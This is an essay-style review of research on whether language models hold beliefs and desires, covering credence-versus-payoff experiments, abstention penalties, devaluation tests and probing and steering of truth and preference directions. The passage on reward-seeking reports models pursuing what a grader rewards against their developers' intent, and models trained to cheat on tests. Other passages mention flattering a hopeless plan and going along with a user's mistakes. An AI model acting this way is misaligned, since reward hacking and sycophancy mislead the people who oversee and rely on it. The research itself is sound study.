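The researchers asked for 16 outputs in each case. Three reported how likely something was: a number, a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision came with no payoffs, and the other 12 used four levels of risk, each described in three ways. For example, a model should make the same choice whether it is told to screen when the probability of disease is at least 20 percent, told that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person, or offered a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Researchers can change the evidence by changing the patient, and the payoffs by changing the odds or how bad each error is.

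Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one hidden number per case, z, could predict all 16 outputs. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they assumed that

log odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The β here measures how sharply choices depend on belief and has nothing to do with the training penalty. They estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

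For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They also accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the outputs. Predictions for the weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relation between z and the outputs, did not detectably improve the predictions.

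The researchers also tested the formula on kinds of decision, and whole domains, that they had left out when fitting it. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate even when both the description of the payoffs and the domain were new. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other outputs together. Once z was known, the strongest models' decisions gave little further indication of the truth, such as whether a patient had kidney disease, so those decisions seem to have used little relevant information that z left out.

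The three descriptions of the payoffs affected weak and strong models differently. Smolin and Wilder calculated the value of z at which a model was equally likely to choose "yes" or "no". Under all three descriptions, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the value its instructions implied. Weaker models were further off, and often required a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to describe even these models as having degrees of belief, though these may not work like precise probabilities.

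These results are good evidence for a belief-like variable behind many outputs. In a separate essay, Wilder says that predictability alone isn't enough for belief, because any behaviour makes sense if we assume strange enough beliefs and preferences. The experiment addresses this worry by requiring one number to fit many decisions in a simple way. The number also has more uses than the bee's mark on its map, since it helps to predict both reports and choices under different payoffs, and this counts against treating it as a pushmi-pullyu representation.

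The experiment gives weaker evidence that z stays fixed when the payoffs change. If the offer of a bet made a model less confident about every patient, fitting a separate α for each prompt would make that drop in confidence look like a stricter standard for betting. This is less of a worry for the strongest models, because one α and one β shared by all three descriptions still predicted their decisions well.

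Smolin and Wilder's evidence does not show that a token probability equals z, because they asked models to reason before answering and inferred z from the answers. Suppose a strong model has a z of 0.15 for a patient and is told to screen anyone whose risk is at least 10 percent. It should recommend screening almost every time, so the token probability of that choice would be close to 1 even though z is 0.15.

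The experiment also doesn't show that rewards in training work like payoffs in a prompt. Smolin and Wilder didn't retrain the models, and a strong model may weigh errors as instructed just because it is good at following instructions. They ranked the models by general capability, so comparing weak and strong models doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

The variable also depends partly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and sampled five stated probabilities after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in these probabilities within a case depended on which reasoning the model had written. A researcher who changes the evidence therefore needs to repeat the experiment over many pieces of reasoning, or a chance difference in reasoning could look like a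 response to the evidence.

### Information about states and about acts

A signal can be more like a report or more like an order, and we can measure which. In the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a message, and a receiver acts on it. As Franke explains in *Signal meaning*, Lewis took a message's indicative meaning to be the states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning to be the acts it triggers. In the simplest games, each state has its own message and its own act, so the message is as much a report as an order, like the bee's dance.

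In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Manolo Martínez and Colin Klein apply such games to signals inside an organism. Pain can come from a burn, a sprain or an overworked muscle, but the right response is nearly always to protect the part that hurts. Knowing that someone is in pain therefore tells us more about what they should do than about what has happened to them.

Suppose half of a language model's prompts describe a coin weighted towards heads and half describe one weighted towards tails. An internal signal is on for 60 percent of the heads-weighted coins and 40 percent of the tails-weighted ones, and the model outputs "heads" exactly when the signal is on. The signal then carries 1 bit of information about the reply but only 0.03 bits about the coin, so it is mostly imperative. Now suppose the signal is on for all the heads-weighted coins and none of the tails-weighted ones,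 but payoffs also affect the reply, so the model outputs "heads" 60 percent of the time when the signal is on and 40 percent when it is off. The signal then carries 1 bit about the coin but only 0.03 bits about the reply, so it is mostly indicative.

This measure is not much use for token probabilities. The software uses them to choose the next word, so they carry information about that word even in a base model. The measure is more useful for an earlier state in the network, or for a variable like z. A patient with a z of 0.15 should be screened under one set of costs and not under another, so z leaves the decision uncertain until we know the costs. But the result depends on the researcher's choice of prompts. If the prompts never varied the costs, z would carry more information about the decision and look more imperative, even though the model had not changed.

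### Penalties for wrong answers

Several researchers have varied the payoffs when a model decides whether to answer or decline. A model that wants points should be more cautious when errors lose more of them. If a wrong answer loses 100 times as many points as a right one gains, and declining loses none, the model should answer only when its credence is above 0.99. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar scoring rule and points out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model's credence matches its real chance of being right.

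Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put penalties for wrong answers, from 0.1 to 100, in the prompt and tested models on school mathematics, graduate-level science and extremely hard exam questions. The models' stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, as we'd expect of a credence, but they also kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 0.67, well below the threshold for answering. Its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. When the researchers applied the right threshold to the model's stated confidence, the score rose to −0.09. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

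One explanation is that the models answer out of habit, regardless of the penalty. They might also have no desire for the points in the prompt. Or, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the confidence a model states may differ from whatever estimate guides its decisions.

The same penalties have a much larger effect when developers build them into the training reward. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first put penalties of up to 100 in prompts for 11 leading models. The models typically declined fewer than 1 percent of questions. They then trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles with a different penalty for each copy. The copy trained with no penalty almost never declined and was wrong about 15 percent of the time. The copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 were wrong less than 2 percent of the time, and declined roughly 5 to 10 percent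 of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

A larger model trained on competition mathematics changed in the same direction. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced its wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent and increased the share of questions it declined to answer from almost none to 34 percent. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on prompts that stated different penalties. It declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but the effect was weak.

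So we can't use a model's response to payoffs in a prompt to predict how it would respond to the same payoffs in training. The trained models seem to have kept some ability to tell easy puzzles from hard ones. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point declined 97 percent of the easy puzzles, then went back to answering about 90 percent of them while still declining nearly all the hard ones. This looks like a change in its standard for answering, but the training could also have changed its estimates.

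Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, comes closest to the four-version design. The main experiments used 12 versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. The prompt showed a model one of its own answers, gave a probability between 20 and 95 percent that the answer was correct, and stated the threshold probability above which answering was worthwhile. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The OLMo 3 models gave the stated probability much more weight than their own assessment of the answer. They therefore responded to the evidence but hardly at all to the payoffs.

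This pattern matches the table's prediction for a credence, but the output was a decision about whether to answer. A habit of answering when confident would produce the same pattern. Researchers therefore need to know both what changes an output and what the output does before they call it a belief.

When Moon's models answered questions without being given a probability, the wording of the prompt affected how often they declined to answer far more than the payoffs did. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

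Moon also trained an OLMo 3 model to decline questions according to a stated threshold, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but at least 93 percent when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. A model that wanted to avoid errors would have no reason to answer more questions when asked to be brief, so the refusals look more like a habit tied to particular wording. After training at four thresholds, the model answered less as the threshold rose, but the request for brevity still made it answer more.

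Some models do respond to payoffs. Moon cites earlier work in which four leading models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, although at high thresholds they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. Two of the other models that Moon tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, followed the threshold fairly well when the prompt supplied a probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but their willingness to answer questions on their own changed by only about three percentage points. This may help explain why Smolin and Wilder's strong models followed payoffs much better. Those models were making decisions about patients and players, so a tendency to answer every question didn't interfere.

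### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists have a standard test of whether an animal acts from habit or to get an outcome. Bouton (2021) describes the usual version in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter gives it pellets and then an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets. A rat that presses less than before was pressing for the pellets, while one that presses as much as ever, even though it would refuse a pellet, was pressing from habit.

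Withholding the pellets is essential because, if pressing still produced them, the rat could learn from the unpleasant result to stop, and even a habit would weaken. Retraining the coin-calling model with a smaller reward has the same problem. A better test would be to convince the model that raters no longer care about "heads", without training it on more calls, and see whether it still says "heads".

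The amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether an action becomes a habit. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, and after more than 1,000 rewards the rats were still pressing to get the food rather than out of habit. Habits formed when every tone brought a reward, but not when only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing when the reward is predictable. The same may not be true of language models, but the result is a reason not to infer a habit from long training alone.

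Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for language-model agents. Researchers would train two copies of an agent to respond to cues to earn rewards, one briefly and the other at length. They would then make one outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. If only the copy with long training kept responding for that outcome, and it could still identify which outcome each response earned, the result would suggest a habit.

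Schulz and Scheuber warn that the behaviour alone would show little, because models learn from text that already describes how habits work, so an agent might act out the expected pattern without having a habit. They suggest asking other language models to predict the results, and giving an untrained copy a written account of the training to see if it behaves the same way. A result that these checks also produce would not be good evidence of a habit or a desire.

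Devaluation can also fail without the experimenter noticing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) points out that an action done for its outcome will look like a habit if the outcome hasn't lost its value. For example, a person who is told that some coins are now worthless may still like collecting them. The penalty experiments may have a similar weakness. If a model never cared about the points in the prompt, its failure to respond to them doesn't show that it has no desires.

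Even a habit might count as a simple kind of desire. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* argues that a system can have preferences without any beliefs. His example is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which action to prefer in each situation without learning what the actions lead to. Spurrett thinks ranking actions in this way is enough for a minimal form of desire. But the ranking wouldn't change if an outcome lost its value, so it is at most a preference for pressing the lever, not a desire for the food. If a tuned model kept saying "heads" after a successful devaluation, we could say that it preferred to say "heads" in Spurrett's sense, but not that it wanted the raters' approval.

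### Changing one part alone

Changing the evidence or the payoffs can't show whether a model has a besire or a compound state. In either case, the model would stop saying "heads" if it learned that raters now prefer "tails", or if it were penalized for saying "heads".

To separate a model's forecast of what raters like from its desire to please them, researchers would have to change one without changing the other. They could change the forecast and check that the model still tries to please raters, or weaken the desire and check that the forecast stays accurate.

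*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports experiments that come close to this. The researchers trained models on documents describing what a grader rewards, then measured how far the models' choices moved towards the grader's preferences. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task over being honest. Models sometimes took the action they believed the grader would reward even when they acknowledged in their written reasoning that their developers intended something else. The documents gave the models a belief about the grader, and the change in behaviour suggests that the models already had some tendency to seek the grader's approval.

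Reinforcement learning seems to strengthen that tendency. On programming tests, OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with the grader as its reinforcement learning progressed. The researchers also tested versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on tests for reward. These versions shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. If they had the same beliefs about the grader as the original, training had made them care more about reward without changing their forecasts, which a compound state allows.

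That condition is hard to check from behaviour. Training a model to cheat might also make it give more weight to documents about graders, which would strengthen the belief along with the desire. And a model trained on documents about a grader may learn to imitate the behaviour they describe without forming a belief about the grader and acting on it. Asking the model what the grader rewards would help, but the same training could also have changed its answer.

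## Evidence from inside the network: whether belief and preference parts can be separated

Retraining a model can change its forecasts and its preferences together, but researchers with access to the network's internals can try to alter one part at a time. If they can alter a part that tracks the truth without affecting a part that tracks reward, and can also do the reverse, then the output comes from two states rather than from a besire, a single state that is both belief and desire. Smith's separability argument relies on the same idea, since depression can remove a person's desire to do something without changing their belief that they should do it.

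A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and revises the list through dozens of layers, adding information about earlier tokens. At the last layer, the list for the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token. We can think of a list of 4,000 numbers as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Much of the research involves looking for directions in that space that correspond to something we understand, such as whether a statement is true.

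### The ideal experiment

Researchers usually look for such a direction with a probe, a small separate program that sees only the activations. For example, they might run a thousand true and false statements through a model and train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe also succeeds on new statements, the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how to check whether a model uses such information, with an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should write "are". If researchers erase the information that the subject is plural, leave everything else intact, and find that the model's verbs no longer agree with their subjects, the model was using that information.

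For the model that calls coin tosses, the ideal experiment would go like this:

1. Train one probe to read which call the model expects raters to like, using prompts that describe different raters. Train another to read how much the model favours pleasing raters over other things, using its choices between them.
2. Test both probes on new subjects and new wordings.
3. Change the activations so that the model expects raters to like "tails". Check that its preference for pleasing raters stays the same, both in the probe's reading and in unrelated choices.
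4. Undo that change and weaken the preference instead. Check that the model still predicts correctly what raters like, including when another speaker is making the call.
5. Record the model's own call each time, and repeat everything with random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance can alter an answer.

If the model has a compound state, step 3 should switch its call to "tails". After step 4, it should still represent what raters like, but this should no longer influence its call. If it has a besire, every attempt to change one part should also change the other, although a crude method could have the same effect on parts that are separate. Two directions at right angles may not be independent either, since later layers can mix them.

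Millière and Buckner also describe a way to diagnose a model's mistakes. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe indicates that the model represents the subject as plural, and changing that representation to singular makes the model write the right verb, the mistake probably came from misrepresenting the subject. A probe could similarly help diagnose flattery by showing whether a model that praises a hopeless business plan represents the plan as promising or hopeless.

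### What would count as a belief inside a network

A probe can easily find something that merely resembles belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements, which a representation can meet to different degrees. *Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about subjects the model ought to know, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. *Coherence* requires it to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. For example, a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent "Paris is not in France" as false.

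*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and every other subject. *Use* means that the model should rely on the representation, as it would on a belief, when it generates text. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

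No single requirement is enough. Earlier researchers trained probes for accuracy alone, and these classified over 80 percent of common facts correctly, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". Coherence alone is too weak because properties other than truth can be coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. A representation that met the first three requirements might still have no effect on the model's output.

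Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these requirements for internal states, but we can apply them to a tuned model's token probability.

| Requirement | Does a tuned token probability meet it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Partly. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, it helped to tell right answers from wrong ones but was far too high. |
| Coherence | Poorly. It belongs to a wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability although they give the same answer. |
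| Uniformity | No. The same 0.98 can reflect a well-known fact, a liking for the number 7 or a decision the model has already written down. |
| Use | Not in the required sense. It settles which word comes next, but the model does not combine it with anything else to reach a decision. |

The most serious objection to treating a token probability as a belief is that later steps never receive it. When the software draws "heads", it passes on the word and not the probability, although later steps can use some of the activations that led to the probability. The degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from many decisions is a better candidate, but their evidence was behavioural and they did not locate it in a network. If a tuned model has beliefs, we should expect to find them in the activations that lead to its token probabilities.

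### Maps of the world and stable goals

There is good evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from several philosophical theories of representation. The conditions are that the states carry information, affect behaviour, support ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and exist because some process selected them for that role.

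Othello-GPT is a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a board, but probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Larger models trained on ordinary text have similar internal maps. In Llama 2, probes could read roughly where places are and when events happened.

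Othello-GPT never received a reward, so its board is no evidence about desire. It is more like the map that a bee could use for several journeys. (Later researchers found that it relies partly on a patchwork of local rules, so the map isn't perfectly consistent either.)

Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for stable dispositions to act is weaker. They take coding agents seriously because these agents break a job into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But the user's prompt supplies the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one. They think the most serious problem is instability, because a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, which makes the behaviour look less like the result of a wish.

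Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the problem of inconsistent behaviour. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that a session of chess has no bearing on a session of poetry. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour, just as a good waiter is chatty at one table and silent at the next. The waiter example would support the compound reading, since his aim stays the same while his estimate of each table changes. But we would need independent evidence of that aim, because otherwise we could explain any inconsistency as an attempt to please someone. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

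### What tuning changes and what it leaves alone

Comparing a model before and after tuning is a rough test of whether belief and preference can be separated. If tuning changes the model's preferences but not how it represents truth, the two are at least partly independent. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with tuned versions, mainly from the Llama and Mistral families. They found a truth direction by subtracting a model's average activations for false statements from its average for true ones, and a refusal direction in the same way from harmful and harmless requests.

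The truth direction was very similar before and after tuning, but the refusal direction was not. Du and colleagues then changed the tuned Llama model's activations using either its own directions or those of its base model.

| Change to the tuned Llama 3.1 8B | Using its own direction | Using the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Move along the truth direction: average share of the largest possible swing between "TRUE" and "FALSE" | 0.76 | 0.78 |
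| Remove the refusal direction: harmful requests refused (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Add the refusal direction: harmless requests refused (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

The base model's truth direction worked as well in the tuned model as its own did, but the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect. Tuning seems to have given the model a new way of deciding what to refuse without replacing its way of representing what is true. Similarly, an engineer could give the Roomba a new cleaning routine without changing its map.

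This evidence does not yet show that belief and desire can be separated. Refusal could be a habit rather than the result of a desire to avoid harm. The tuned models had also been through several kinds of training, so the change may not be due to reward. And the researchers measured truth by asking for "TRUE" or "FALSE" when the models had nothing to gain from a false answer. A model might still represent truth as it did before tuning on those questions, but represent it differently when a user plainly hopes to hear something else.

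*MENTIS* (Saha, Raina and colleagues, 2026) isolates the last stage of tuning more closely. It compares four pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 families. One model in each pair had learned to follow instructions, and the other had then been trained further on people's preferences. The researchers ran both on LITMUS, a set of 20,439 prompts about values and safety. Their main measure, "torsion", is roughly how much a model's activations rotate between one layer and the next.

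Preference training changed torsion more for normative concepts, such as justice, than for factual ones, with average shifts of 1.74 and 1.47 respectively. The change was greatest around layer 14 in Mistral and layers 29 to 30 in OLMo 2. For single prompts, the shifts were only 0.002 to 0.008 from a starting level of about 0.98, but they were much larger than the differences found by comparing a model with itself.

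The shift for factual concepts was 84 percent as large as the shift for normative ones, and the concept with the largest shift was war, which LITMUS classes as factual. The study therefore does not show that preference training alters values and mostly spares facts. It is also correlational, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not test the effect of altering any activations.

The subtitle of *MENTIS* uses "belief" in a narrow sense, to mean the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probability of a target token, here the first token of a reference answer. Every output has such a direction. In the coin example, one would raise the probability of "heads" whether the model expected heads, wanted to say "heads" or said it from habit. *MENTIS* is therefore evidence about where preference training changes a network, but not about whether a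 belief or a desire has changed.

### Moving truth and moving preference

Steering experiments come closer to the ideal, because they change activations and record the effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along truth directions switched models' answers between "True" and "False" in almost every case, except in Qwen, where steering was less effective on some sets of questions. These directions clearly affect models' answers, but to show that they work as beliefs, researchers would also have to find that steering changes advice or plans that depend on the facts, as in the umbrella example.

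The most thorough study of preferences is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). They repeatedly offered two tuned models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a choice between two tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a piece of fiction. From these choices they calculated how strongly each model favoured each of thousands of tasks, then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations. The probe worked well even on kinds of task absent from its training data.

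They then steered Gemma by adding the preference direction to the words describing one task and subtracting it from the words describing the other. The model chose the first task about 1 percent or about 99 percent of the time, depending on the sign of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The same method did not produce such a large shift in Qwen, so the result may not hold for all models.

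The direction also seems to represent how favourable a task is to the model, not just what the task is about. Normally, the probe scored harmless replies above harmful ones, but it reversed this order for the same replies when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. A comparison probe that used a separate program's encoding of the same text did not reverse the order.

This is the best evidence so far for a preference part that one can find and move. It is less clear that this part is separate from belief, because the same probe also distinguished true statements from false ones. The average scores of the two groups were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and about 1.3 in Qwen. Perhaps the network uses a single representation for "true" and "good", as we would expect if it had besires.

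A more ordinary explanation is that an assistant that has learned to prefer saying true things will score a true sentence above a false one. An honest witness is likewise more willing to sign an accurate statement, and her willingness depends on her belief but is not the same state. One could test this explanation by steering the preference direction and asking the model factual questions. If the model began asserting that Paris is in Spain but still used the right country to plan a train journey, its preference would have changed but its belief would not. The main steering experiments by Gilg and colleagues recorded which tasks Gemma chose, so they don't settle this.

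Another result is harder to reconcile with the compound reading. Gilg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu, Song and Wang, who found a single "Valence-Assent Axis" in a tuned Qwen model. Moving the model along this axis changed both its desire-like judgements of how good something was and its belief-like judgements of whether something was true.

But both tasks may end in something like a yes or a no. A person nods to agree that it is raining and nods to accept an umbrella, and anyone who controlled her neck could change both answers without changing her beliefs or desires. The axis might similarly be a shared route to the output. To test this, researchers could try to separate the two kinds of judgement at earlier layers, and check whether shifting activations along the axis also changes longer plans that don't require a yes or no.

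Probes may also miss a change that matters. Gilg and colleagues found that steering Gemma worked best at layer 23, while their probe generalised best at layer 32, so a preference may be easiest to read at one layer and have the most effect at another. In the ideal experiment, then, both the preference probe's reading and the model's choices would have to stay the same to show that the preference had not changed. Researchers would also need to record how strongly the model favours each answer, because steering can shift the margin between two answers without changing which one the model gives (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026).

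### Believing that one wants something

One proposal for making models honest depends on a close connection between the belief and preference parts. Developers would train a model on documents that describe it as disliking lies until it believed the description, hoping that the belief would produce the dislike.

A woman's belief that she likes running usually comes from liking it, but if she persuades herself for long enough that she likes it, she may come to like it. People also put their reactions into words, look for patterns in them and form principles, which guide their long-term decisions more than passing feelings do. If a powerful AI made its largest decisions by reflecting in this way, its beliefs about its own values might matter more than the urges training gave it.

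The belief "I dislike lying" has the mind-to-world direction of fit, and it can be false. Many people sincerely believe that they are generous but give very little away. Philosophers who follow Hume would expect the belief to change behaviour only with the help of some other desire, such as a desire to live up to one's own description. On Gregory's view, desires are beliefs about reasons, so the relevant belief would be that there is reason not to lie, which has a different content from the belief that one dislikes lying.

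In a language model, the belief can lead to the behaviour in another way. If the model has learned to write as its character would, it can use a description of that character to work out what to write. It could then avoid lies because it expects itself to avoid them, even if it doesn't want to be honest.

When Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the models became more likely to choose tasks about cheese, and the preference probe's scores closely tracked the change in choices. Telling a model what it likes can therefore change both what it writes and the internal state that seems to guide its choices, at least while the sentence is in the prompt. But such a sentence is also an instruction to play a part, and training on documents might work differently.

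After the training, researchers could run a fairer test by convincing the model that the documents were fabricated and that it has no particular dislike of lying. If it then began to lie whenever lying was useful, its honesty had depended on the belief that it disliked lying. If it gave up that belief but still avoided lying even when that put it at a disadvantage, it would have something closer to a desire, separate from the belief.

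### Do internal methods need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that the search for beliefs and desires inside networks starts at the wrong level. They consider the methods too fragile and the results too dependent on the concepts researchers bring to them. In Othello-GPT, for instance, a probe for "black" and "white" squares gives very different results from one for "mine" and "yours".

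A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Like a belief, an acceptance can guide what someone says, fit with their other claims and cover any subject, so a probe might well mistake it for a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by how they change: a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance varies with what is at stake. A tuned model could easily have acceptances, for example if it goes along with a user's mistake because users dislike correction. Steering its "truth" direction would then change what it was prepared to assume, not what it believed.

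Friedman and Duede recommend studying behaviour first, in many kinds of conversation and with different tools available. They borrow an example from neuroscience, about fish that find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's responses with signals that covered the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that prey produces a much narrower signal. Using narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

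This is a good objection to labelling a direction "belief" without testing it further. It is weaker against the separation experiment, which also tests behaviour but lets researchers control what happens inside the model. The experiment could also help distinguish acceptance from belief. Researchers could keep the evidence the same, make a mistake more serious, and see whether the model's position along the truth direction changes. They couldn't tell from the model's answer alone whether the higher stakes had changed what it took to be true or only what it was willing to say, because the answer might change in either case. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, and the scientists in their example still had to look inside the fish to find the filter.

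Gilg and colleagues followed roughly this order. They began with thousands of choices, looked for an internal direction that predicted them, and then tested it on other topics and characters. But their results give some support to the charge of fragility. When they compared the ordinary Qwen assistant with a version further trained to be a sadist, a preference probe trained on either one was almost useless on the other. So even if belief and preference could be separated in one character, the separation would have to be tested again in the next.
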